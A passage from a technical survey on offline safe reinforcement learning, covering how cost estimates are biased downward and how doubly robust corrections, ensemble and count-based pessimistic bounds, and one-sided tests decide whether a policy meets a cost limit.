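where $\epsilon_{a'}$ is the error for action $a'$ and averages zero. Suppose three actions have the same true cost-to-go and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate is then 0.042 too low on average. The recursion carries this error back to earlier steps, so if new errors of the same size enter at each of five decisions, the total understatement is about 0.21, more than the whole cost limit in the one-decision example.

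Gao and colleagues argue that algorithms with a separate policy network have the same bias, because they adjust the policy to lower the estimated cost. They tested two such algorithms by comparing the estimated costs with average costs over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across the environments they used.

As a remedy, MICE stores recently visited unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. This brought the estimates close to the true costs and reduced violations. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so adding a larger number to every cost estimate is not reliably safer.

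In these online experiments, the algorithm kept running its current policy and collecting new data, for 10 million steps in total. MICE tunes its correction using the costs observed in those runs as a stand-in for the true cost. An analyst with a fixed log has no such runs, and so won't see new violations that would reveal the estimate was too low.

### How the multiplier responds

In algorithms that enforce the limit with a multiplier, an underestimate of cost also weakens the penalty. A common update is

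$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose going fast earns 0.14 more reward than going slow, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 1. Going fast really costs 0.28 more, so with correct costs the optimiser prefers fast only when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. It starts by going slow. The estimated cost of 0.02 is under the limit of 0.20, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.18 per update until it drops below 0.5 and the optimiser switches to fast. The estimated cost is then 0.30, and $\lambda$ rises again. The multiplier ends up moving back and forth around 0.5, and the controller goes fast in about 64% of rounds, which puts the average cost at the limit.

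With the wrong cost model, going fast appears to add only 0.08 to the safety cost, so the optimiser chooses it whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.75, which is the case from the start. The estimated cost is 0.10 instead of 0.30, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.10 per update and reaches zero after ten updates.

One response, used in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023), is to fit one cost function to guide the policy and another to set the multiplier. The first is fitted with a term that raises predicted costs for the policy's actions relative to the logged ones. The second is fitted without this term because the multiplier depends on whether the actual cost is above or below the limit. In the practical version of the algorithm, the multiplier takes its maximum value if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero otherwise, so an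 estimate of 0.092 would remove the penalty immediately.

The second cost function is not an independent check, because both cost functions are fitted to the same dataset. Hong and colleagues' theory accounts for selection by requiring a sample size that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, in line with the $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ bound above. But it assumes that the log covers every candidate policy and that the model class contains every candidate's true cost-to-go function, so it does not apply when the model class is misspecified.

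On five simulated robot tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, the algorithm's average costs were 0.93, 2.29, 2.42, 3.38 and 3.53, so it exceeded the limit on four of them. Underestimated cost would explain this, but so would incomplete optimisation, and the final costs alone are not enough to tell which was responsible.

### When the doubly robust correction helps

The DR correction removes a cost model's error on average if the log contains the relevant actions and outcomes, the importance ratios are correct, and the runs used for the correction were not used to choose the model or the policy. The table shows the correction applied to the examples above.

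| Source of the error | True cost | Model's estimate | Average DR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice not recorded, behaviour probabilities estimated from the log | 0.272 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Ice not recorded, actual behaviour probabilities recorded | 0.272 | 0.110 | 0.272 |
| One prediction for all following distances | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Classifier labels every run safe | 0.272 | 0 | 0.272 |
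| No logged runs at 80 km/h | 0.320 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Supervisor prevented every harm | 0.272 | 0 | 0 |

DR corrects the smoothing and classification errors because the harmful runs are in the log and only the model's use of them was wrong. It cannot correct for runs or outcomes missing from the log.

The correction also fails when an operator evaluates a policy on the same data used to choose it. If the operator compares 100 violating policies by their DR estimates on 1,000 logged runs and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages 0.160, as calculated above. Choosing the policy on half the log and evaluating it on the other half removes this bias. The standard error rises to 0.063 because each half has only 500 runs, but the chosen policy passes about 13% of the time, compared with 99.6% when the operator reuses the whole log.

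This protection weakens if the operator tests another policy on the second half after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten violating policies passes is about 74%.

### When the ratios and the model are both wrong

If the behaviour probabilities have to be estimated, both the ratios and the cost model may be wrong. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this case in a simulated survey where about half the people do not respond. The true average outcome is 210, but respondents average 200 and non-respondents 220. The outcome and the probability of responding both depend on four characteristics, but the analyst sees only distorted versions of them.

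The usual models fitted to these distorted variables look trustworthy. In one sample, the regression explained 81% of the variation in the outcome, and its residuals showed little sign of a problem. The wrong models' fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct models' fitted values, for both the outcome and the response probabilities.

The table gives errors over 1,000 simulated samples. Regression alone corresponds to the direct method, and weighting alone to importance sampling with rescaled weights.

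| Estimator | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 1,000 people | Median absolute error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong regression alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone, wrong probabilities | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| DR, only the regression wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| DR, only the probabilities wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| DR, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

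DR worked as intended when one of its two models was correct. When both were wrong, it did far worse than the wrong regression alone, and a larger sample made it worse still. In samples of 1,000 people, the DR estimates averaged 189 and the regression estimates averaged 209. If the outcome were a cost with a limit of 205, an operator would reject the policy based on the average regression estimate but accept it based on the average DR estimate. A few extreme samples account for much of this gap, but DR also had a larger median error, so it was worse in typical samples too.

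Kang and Schafer trace the poor performance to a few very large weights, which arise when an estimated probability is close to zero. The same can happen in the running example. Suppose the analyst's model gives a logged fast run a behaviour probability of 0.001, so that the ratio is 900. If the run was harmless and the cost model predicted 0.10, this one run among 1,000 logs lowers the DR estimate by 900 × 0.10/1,000 = 0.09, from a correct 0.272 to 0.182.

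The journal published replies alongside the paper. *Comment* (2007), on DR estimators with highly variable weights, shows that the weights in this simulation have a very large variance, which makes the DR estimates skewed and unstable. It also quotes a warning from 2000 that a plain outcome model may be preferable under these conditions. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, praise the choice of such a simple problem and describe the debate as one between two schools of statisticians, those who rely on modelling the outcome and those who rely on weighting.

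The first of these replies limits the criticism to cases with extreme weights, which an analyst can check for before using the estimate. Kang and Schafer say that unusually large weights may mean the probability model is wrong and needs revising. They advise against simply deleting the respondents with the largest weights, who provide the best information about people who did not respond. In a safety log, the corresponding runs are those in which the behaviour policy took an action it rarely takes but the target policy often would.

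Several changes to the DR estimator, including rescaling the weights, reduced its error, but no version that Kang and Schafer tried improved on plain regression. They stress that the simulation does not represent every problem. Their regression did well because the observed variables predicted the outcome closely, and they note that a regression with no predictive power returns the respondents' average. Likewise, a cost model that cannot predict rare harms returns the behaviour policy's own harm rate, which is 0.048 in the running example. The simulation therefore gives good reason to distrust DR when the estimated ratios are extreme, but it does little to justify trusting the cost model instead.

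### Ratios that work for training but not for evaluation

Learned ratios can be the wrong kind for estimating cost even when none of them is extreme. The DICE family of methods, which includes Lee and colleagues' COptiDICE, learns the marginal density ratio $w(s,a)$. Averaging $w(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over the log then estimates the new policy's cost. Later versions stopped differentiating through the predicted value of the next state during training. This "semi-gradient" change made training more stable and increased reward.

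Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the change also alters what the ratios mean. In the version they analyse, the learned ratios satisfy

$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_b(a|s)=1\quad\text{in every state.}$$

The one-step ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi_b(a|s)$ accounts for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states those actions lead to. The estimate is therefore the cost of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited.

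In the earlier example, the brakes overheat in one run in 1,000 under the behaviour policy and in 73% of runs under the target policy. Suppose hot brakes lead to harm with probability 0.5 at the fourth decision, whatever the controller does, and harm is impossible otherwise. The target policy's true expected cost is 0.36. The correct ratio for the state with hot brakes is 729, but one-step ratios average 1 in every state, so using them gives an estimate of 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

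These ratios can still train a policy, because training only requires the relative weights of the actions within each state. High reward therefore does not show that the cost estimate is valid. Kim and colleagues report that using the ratios directly to enforce a cost limit fails completely.

Their solution keeps the one-step ratios and separately estimates how often the new policy visits each state. They tested the resulting estimates on reward in three simulated walking tasks.

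| Task | Error with one-step ratios | Error after adding state ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 |
| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. Kim and colleagues then used the corrected ratios to set the multiplier in a constrained algorithm, CORSDICE, and tested it on 38 tasks. CORSDICE's average cost was below the limit on all 38, while COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 25.

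## Pessimistic upper bounds on cost from ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A doubly robust correction needs logged examples of the actions that the target policy would take. Where the log has none, an analyst can raise the model's cost estimate by an amount that reflects how wrong the model might be. The result is a pessimistic bound, but it holds only if the added amount is at least as large as the model's error.

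The idea comes from work on reward. MOPO and MOReL, two algorithms from 2020, lower the reward wherever their models are uncertain, which keeps an optimiser from exploiting the models' mistakes. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) extended MOPO's analysis to cost, where the penalty raises the estimate.

### From simulated cost to an upper bound

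The proof uses the same recursion as the simulation lemma, with $V_t$ and $\hat V_t$ again the true and modelled expected costs from step $t$ onwards. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V_{t+1}(s')]$ gives

$$V_t(s)-\hat V_t(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[e_t(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V_{t+1}(s')-\hat V_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big],$$

where

$$e_t(s,a)=c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big)[V_{t+1}(s')]$$

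is the amount by which the model understates cost at one step. The remaining term is the same difference one step later. Repeating the argument to the end of the run gives

$$J_c-\hat J_c=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}e_t(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Now suppose that a penalty $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as $e_t(s,a)$ for every state, action and step. Replacing $e_t$ with $u$ can only increase the right-hand side, so

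$$J_c\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\hat c(s_t,a_t)+u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The earlier form of the lemma averaged the model's errors over the states that the target policy reaches in reality. This form averages them over simulated states, so the analyst can compute the whole bound inside the model.

The penalty must also cover dangers that the simulation never reaches. In the earlier example of overheating brakes, a model that omits overheating never simulates hot brakes. Because $e_t$ includes the true later cost, the penalty on the third fast decision must be at least 0.5, the probability of harm once the brakes are hot.

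Ma and colleagues prove the result for infinite discounted runs with known immediate costs, so the only model error is in the transitions. They assume that the true later cost, divided by a constant $\beta$, belongs to a function class $\mathcal F$. They define $d_{\mathcal F}$ as the largest difference, over all functions in $\mathcal F$, between a function's averages under the true and modelled next-state distributions. The one-step error is at most $\gamma\beta\,d_{\mathcal F}$, so if $u\ge d_{\mathcal F}$ everywhere, the penalised cost $c+\gamma\beta u$ gives an upper bound on the true cost.

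The bound holds for every policy at once, so an optimiser that searches thousands of policies for a low penalised cost cannot find one that only appears to meet the limit, which could happen with noisy estimates.

When costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the analyst can take $\mathcal F$ to be all functions between 0 and 1 and set $\beta=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The distance $d_{\mathcal F}$ is then the total variation distance. (Ma and colleagues allow functions between −1 and 1, which doubles the distance, but the narrower range is enough because costs are non-negative.) With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, a total variation error of 0.001 at every step adds 9.9 to the bound, when the highest possible discounted cost is 100.

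### Penalties based on counts

With finitely many states and actions, the analyst can derive a penalty from $n(s,a)$, the number of times that each pair appears in the data. Ma and colleagues use

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. They show that, with probability $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the limit with this penalty also meets it in reality. In an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and $\delta=0.05$, reducing the penalty to 0.001 would take about 79 million visits to every state and action. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy passes. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with an adjustable constant $\kappa$ that no longer carries the guarantee.

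The running example has only one decision, so the analyst can bound the two harm probabilities directly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability, gives a penalty of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ per action for 95% confidence that both bounds hold. The table assumes that the observed harm rates equal the true ones.

| Logged runs | Bound for the behaviour policy | Bound for the target policy | Largest share of fast decisions accepted |
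|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.220 | 0.673 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.399 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.065 | 0.312 | 54% |
| True values | 0.048 | 0.272 | 64% |

The bound correctly rejects the target policy at every log size, but it also rejects policies that meet the limit of 0.20. With 100 logs it rejects even the behaviour policy, whose true cost is less than a quarter of the limit.

These bounds are valid because the analyst estimates the harm from going fast separately. Suppose instead that the model is misspecified and predicts 0.10 for fast, however many runs it is fitted to. With the same penalty, the target policy's estimated cost is 0.219 with 1,000 logged runs and 0.132 with 10,000. The operator rejects the policy when using the smaller log but accepts it when using the larger one, because the penalty shrinks as data accumulate while the model's error stays the same.

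### Ensembles in place of counts

Counts are useless when states are continuous, because almost no state occurs twice. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same log with different random initializations, or on different resamples of it. The analyst treats disagreement between the members as a sign of uncertainty. The bound can be the highest cost any member predicts, or the members' average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The first is valid only if at least one member predicts a cost at least as high as the true cost, and the second only if the multiple is large enough.

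Some penalties do not measure disagreement. Ma and colleagues use the variance between ensemble members' predictions for image inputs, but for robot states their penalty is the largest amount of noise that any member predicts in the next state. This noise penalty stays high for a random event even when the model predicts its probability exactly. When cost is a yes-or-no event, they add the penalty to the predicted log-odds of harm and count the step as a full violation if the sum is above zero. In the running example, the true log-odds of harm for going fast are −0.85, so a penalty of 0.8 would give it a cost of 0 and a penalty of 0.9 would give it a cost of 1. This can steer a planner away from danger, but an operator cannot compare the resulting cost with a limit of 0.20.

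Guo and colleagues apply the second construction to the cost-to-go function. Their algorithm, DRCORL, trains $E$ separate cost-to-go functions and uses

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q_c(s,a)+k\cdot\operatorname{Std}_{i\le E}\big(Q_c^{i}(s,a)\big)$$

to decide whether the current policy violates the limit. They add the standard deviation in each state before averaging over states, which makes the bound more cautious. Suppose that one function predicts 0.1 in one state and 0.3 in an equally likely second state, and another function predicts the reverse. Both estimate the policy's cost at 0.2, so their overall estimates agree perfectly, but Guo and colleagues' bound is $0.2+0.1k$.

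Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four simulated robot tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. Its average costs were 0.89, 0.00, 0.79 and 0.30. A policy that imitated the whole dataset exceeded the limit on all four tasks, and its rewards were only 0.04 to 0.12 higher than DRCORL's, on a scale where 1 is the best run in the data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the upper bound, because DRCORL also keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy and uses a special rule to combine reward and cost updates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound narrows the set of policies DRCORL can choose.

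### When the members share an error

The members of an ensemble all learn from the same log and usually have the same form. Suppose five models in the running example predict 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for fast, and all correctly predict 0.02 for slow. The highest of the five estimates of the target policy's cost is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.110. The policy passes even on this estimate, but its true cost is 0.272, which violates the limit.

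We can write member $i$'s prediction as

$$\hat c_i=c+b+e_i,$$

where $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own deviation. The spread of the ensemble depends only on the $e_i$, so $b$ could be anything. Here $b$ is −0.20 for fast, and the standard deviation between members is 0.014. The multiple $k$ would have to be at least 8.5 for the operator to reject the policy and about 14 for the bound to reach the true cost. Adding members does little. With 1,000 members and normally distributed deviations of the same size, the highest estimate would average 0.133.

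In the earlier driving example, an ensemble can pass an unsafe policy because all its members extrapolate in the same way. The log covers speeds of 30 to 50 km/h, but the target policy drives at 80 km/h, where the true harm probability is 0.32, above the limit of 0.20. An ensemble of straight lines, each fitted to a resample of the log, predicts about 0.083 at that speed. The standard deviation between the lines is about 0.085 with 100 logged runs, 0.027 with 1,000 and 0.008 with 10,000. The average plus two standard deviations is 0.25 with 100 runs and 0.14 with 1,000. It falls below the limit, and the policy passes, once the log has more than about 210 runs.

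Disagreement among ensemble members can be more informative when the members have different functional forms. A quadratic curve through the three logged probabilities predicts 0.16 at 80 km/h, and an exponential curve predicts 0.32. All three forms fit the logged speeds almost equally well. The highest prediction is therefore an upper bound on the true probability only if the analyst included the exponential curve. If harm instead levelled off above 50 km/h, including that curve would make the operator reject a safe policy.

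### Sampling models that must all meet the limit

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of diversity by drawing models at random from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that represents what the analyst considered possible before seeing the data. The algorithm, SBSRL, then trims each model to fit the observed data and accepts only policies that meet a slightly lowered cost limit under every model.

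Suppose the log in the running example contains no fast runs, and the analyst draws five harm probabilities for fast uniformly between 0 and 1. All five would be below the true value of 0.30 only 0.24% of the time, so the highest would nearly always be a valid bound. But the highest of five such draws averages 0.83. With that bound, the operator would accept only policies that go fast at most 22% of the time, although the true harm probability would allow up to 64%.

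The guarantee depends on at least one draw being close to the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues assume that the true dynamics differ from a known prior guess by at most a known amount $B$, measured in a norm that penalises rough functions. They show that

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\right)}$$

draws are enough for one of them to be within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, with probability $1-\delta$. Here $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the process, centred on zero, stays within $\zeta$ of zero. If $B=2$, $\phi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 440 draws are enough in one dimension, but four dimensions require about 1.5 billion.

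Because even the closest draw is slightly wrong, SBSRL lowers the limit by

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{H^2c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the transitions. For runs of 100 steps in four dimensions, with $c_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, keeping this reduction to 0.1 requires $\zeta$ to be 0.0000005. A smaller $\zeta$ makes $\phi(\zeta)$ larger, so the required number of draws rises further. Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer draws were enough in practice.

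They compared SBSRL with a version that imposed the limit only on the average model. In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL met the limit in every training episode and earned nearly the highest possible reward, whereas the average-model version violated the limit in both tasks. They also tested both versions on a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid a pile of tyres, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. The average-model version's collisions during training had a higher safety cost.

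These results support checking every model instead of the average. But SBSRL collected new data throughout, and its safety theorem requires an initial policy that is safe under every model the analyst considers possible. An operator with a fixed log can use the same construction, because the theorem covers the first policy as well as later ones. However, the operator cannot tell from the log whether the chosen $B$ is large enough for actions the behaviour policy never took.

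### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

An analyst can also skip measuring uncertainty and assign a high cost to any action that looks dangerous or unfamiliar. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, do this with an algorithm called FASP. It trains a generative model on the log, uses it to invent new pairs of states and actions, and keeps those that a classifier labels unsafe or that differ markedly from the logged ones. The cost-to-go function then has to fit the logged data while satisfying

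$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{generated pairs}}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]\ge\epsilon .$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ has to be chosen carefully, because setting it equal to the policy's cost limit can let through a policy that mostly takes unfamiliar actions. Tao and colleagues use the same symbol for both. Suppose that the behaviour policy in the running example always goes slow, and the analyst raises the cost of the unfamiliar fast action to the limit of 0.20. A target policy that goes slow 10% of the time then has an estimated cost of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182, so it passes. It would fail only if the threshold were above 0.22.

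The constraint also applies only to the average, so half the generated actions could have an estimated cost of 0.40 and the other half zero. Tao and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty lifts every generated pair above the threshold. But their proof divides by each pair's frequency in the log, so it does not cover pairs that never occur there, which is where a higher cost is most needed.

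On nine simulated tasks with a scaled cost limit of 1, FASP's average cost was never above 0.21, and its rewards averaged 0.72. Costs so far below the limit suggest that it passed up safe policies with higher rewards. For example, on a task where a car drives in a circle, a competing algorithm earned a reward of 0.75 at a cost of 0.95, while FASP earned 0.67 at a cost of 0.07.

These results can't be reliably compared with Guo and colleagues' results for DRCORL, because the two papers disagree about CPQ, a competing method that both report on the HalfCheetah and Hopper speed-limit tasks. Guo and colleagues find CPQ unsafe on HalfCheetah, with a cost of 14.7, and safe on Hopper. Tao and colleagues find it safe on HalfCheetah and unsafe on Hopper, with a cost of 15.31.

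### Upper bounds from the log alone

COptiDICE, by Lee and colleagues, obtains its upper bound without simulating anything. It first learns the marginal density ratio $w(s,a)$. It then looks for the reweighting of the log that makes the estimated cost as high as possible while staying close to the original data:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\text{log})\le\epsilon .$$

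$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A further condition keeps the reweighted visits consistent with the transitions. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the ordinary estimate, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes it more cautious.

In the running example, the consistency condition keeps the share of fast runs at 10%, so the reweighting can only make harm more common within each action. With $\epsilon=0.00135$, a reasonable value for 1,000 logs, the reweighting raises the harm rate for fast from 0.30 to about 0.38 and the target policy's estimated cost to about 0.34. The operator would then accept policies that go fast up to about half the time. The Hoeffding bound rejects more safe policies, since with the same number of logs it accepts only those that go fast at most 36% of the time.

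The bound accounts for noise in the log but not for errors in the ratios or harms that nobody recorded. In the earlier example of a supervisor who prevented every harm, the bound is zero for any value of $\epsilon$.

Lee and colleagues tested the bound on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.10. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.09, every algorithm that stayed close to the logged behaviour benefited, but this didn't guarantee a safe policy. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.11, staying close to it meant copying its violations. In that case, only the version of COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met the limit, and it gave up some reward when the log was small.

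A limit on how far the policy may depart from the behaviour policy can also provide a bound of its own. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state, in either direction. The term $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much more the behaviour policy's actions would cost than the new policy's own. The operator can measure the first term directly from the log, without a cost model. For the single decision in the running example, $\gamma$ is 0, and the bound accepts policies that go fast up to about 15% of the time. For the target policy, it gives a value above 1, the highest possible cost. If the behaviour policy itself violates the limit, this bound accepts nothing.

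### How large the penalty should be

Most of these constructions have a number that sets the degree of caution, such as $\kappa$, $k$ or $\epsilon$. Ma and colleagues adjust theirs after each training episode. If $J_c(\pi_t)$ is the real cost of the policy just deployed and $d$ is the limit, the rule is

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_t)-d)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty grows after a costly deployment and shrinks after a cheap one. They compared the rule with fixed values of $\kappa$ on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, over 100 training episodes.

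| Penalty size $\kappa$ | Reward | Cost (limit 152) | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adjusted | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

A penalty ten times too large left the robot nearly still, and one ten times too small hardly reduced violations. In 100 random gridworlds, Ma and colleagues found that the same fixed $\kappa$ could be too small in one grid and too large in another. The version with an adjusted $\kappa$ had no violations in any of them.

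The rule depends on feedback that an operator with only a log does not have. In the running example, deploying the target policy would raise $\kappa$ by an average of $0.072\,\alpha$ per run. With $\alpha=0.1$, raising $\kappa$ by 1 would take about 139 runs, and about 38 of them would end in harm. If the operator used the model's own estimate instead of the real cost, each update would reduce the penalty until it reached zero, because that estimate, 0.092, is below the limit.

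FASP has a similar setting. It labels a logged action unsafe if a high enough cost follows within a set number of steps, and looking further ahead makes it label more actions unsafe. The table shows rewards with scaled costs in brackets, and a scaled cost above 1 violates the limit.

| Steps ahead | Car-Circle | Point-Goal | Ant-Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 (2.40) | 0.97 (4.50) | 1.21 (2.66) |
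| 6 | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.83 (1.13) | 0.89 (1.22) |
| 14 | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.86 (0.46) | 0.83 (0.07) |
| 24 | 0.62 (0.00) | 0.31 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.00) |
| 32 | 0.53 (0.00) | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.00) |

Six steps worked best on Car-Circle but were unsafe on the other two tasks. Fourteen steps were safe on all three but lost a third of the reward on Car-Circle. Tao and colleagues could tell this because they ran each policy in a simulator that supplied its true cost.

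Final costs are only indirect evidence that a penalty tracks a model's errors. A policy can have a low cost because its bound was accurate, because the penalty was far too large, or because the algorithm kept it close to safe behaviour. An analyst can test this directly for each action in the log by comparing the ensemble's spread with its actual error. In the running example, about 30 of 100 logged fast runs end in harm, while the five models predict between 8 and 12, so their spread is far too small.

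This check can be falsely reassuring for actions outside the log. With 1,000 runs in the driving example, the straight line's error is less than one standard deviation of the ensemble at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, so an analyst who chose $k$ from those speeds would conclude that 1 is enough. But at 80 km/h the error is nearly nine standard deviations, and the bound is 0.11 for a policy whose true cost is 0.32.

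## Deciding whether the cost limit is met

After estimating the target policy's cost, an operator still needs a rule for accepting or rejecting the policy. A false acceptance means accepting a policy that violates the limit, and a false rejection means rejecting one that meets it. The most accurate estimator does not always give the fewest false acceptances.

### Accuracy and false acceptances

Mean squared error, the yardstick that Thomas and Brunskill use, ignores the sign of an error. Suppose an estimator is roughly normal, with bias $\beta$ and standard error $\sigma$, and the operator accepts any policy whose estimate is below $d$. A policy with true cost $J_c$ then passes with probability

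$$\Phi\left(\frac{d-J_c-\beta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An unbiased estimator passes a violating policy less than half the time, and less often as the log grows. If the estimator understates cost by more than the policy exceeds the limit, the policy passes more than half the time, and a larger log brings the probability closer to 1.

In the running example, the direct method has a slightly lower mean squared error at 50 logs than the doubly robust (DR) estimator with the same wrong model. But the policy passes every time under the direct method at 50, 100 and 1,000 logs, while under DR it passes 36%, 31% and 5% of the time, respectively.

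*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) argues that mean squared error and the usual measures of selection accuracy do not capture the risk of deploying a bad policy. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library, therefore also reports how often an estimator is wrong about whether a policy meets a safety threshold, and how many of the selected policies violate it.

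A biased estimator can still lead to the right decision if the bias is too small to change it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested this by simulating a method in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. The task was to choose $N$ from logged data, and a choice counted as harmful if it did worse than $N=1$. An estimator that relied on the reward model alone made no harmful choices when that model's error was 0.4 or less. At 0.6, it chose the largest $N$, and its choice was harmful in all 300 repetitions. DR and importance weighting made no harmful choices.

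### The one-sided rule

The operator can make false acceptances rarer by adding a margin to the estimate. DR is an average of one score per logged run, so its standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores. The rule is to accept the policy only if

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}<d .$$

Here $\delta$ is the false acceptance rate the operator will tolerate, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is the matching normal quantile, 1.645 for 5%. A policy that violates the limit can pass only if the left-hand side is below its true cost, so if this happens in at most 5% of logs, the false acceptance rate is also at most 5%. This argument holds only if the importance ratios are correct and the policy and model were chosen without the runs used in the test.

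The rule does not limit false rejections. A policy that goes fast half the time has a true cost of 0.16, so it meets the limit of 0.20. With 1,000 logs, the rule accepts this policy only about half the time. Accepting it 95% of the time takes about 4,200 logs.

A margin can change the verdict even when the data come from the policy being evaluated. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) computed upper bounds on expected cost from episodes that trained policies had run. Two tasks met the cost limit on the point estimate but not on the upper bound. In one, all the trained policies were within budget, but the bound exceeded the budget by 1.1. In the other, two of the five policies had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the rest were between 4.7 and 7.3. The paper also reports that even with an ideal reference method, a quarter of episodes exceeded the budget, which a limit on average cost permits.

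Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a one-sided test to language models. They train a language model on one set of prompts under a deliberately strict cost constraint, then generate responses to held-out prompts and score them with a learned cost model. They release the language model only if an upper bound on the mean score is within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the practitioner may go back to the base model.

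This test needs no importance ratios because the new policy generates the test responses. But the guarantee covers the cost model's scores, not actual harm, so the test cannot detect a cost model that understates harm. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay the same after deployment, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. They observed no failures in 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, which an exact binomial calculation shows is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%.

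### Hoeffding and normal margins

The normal margin is an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for any log size, as long as the scores lie in a known range of width $b$:

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

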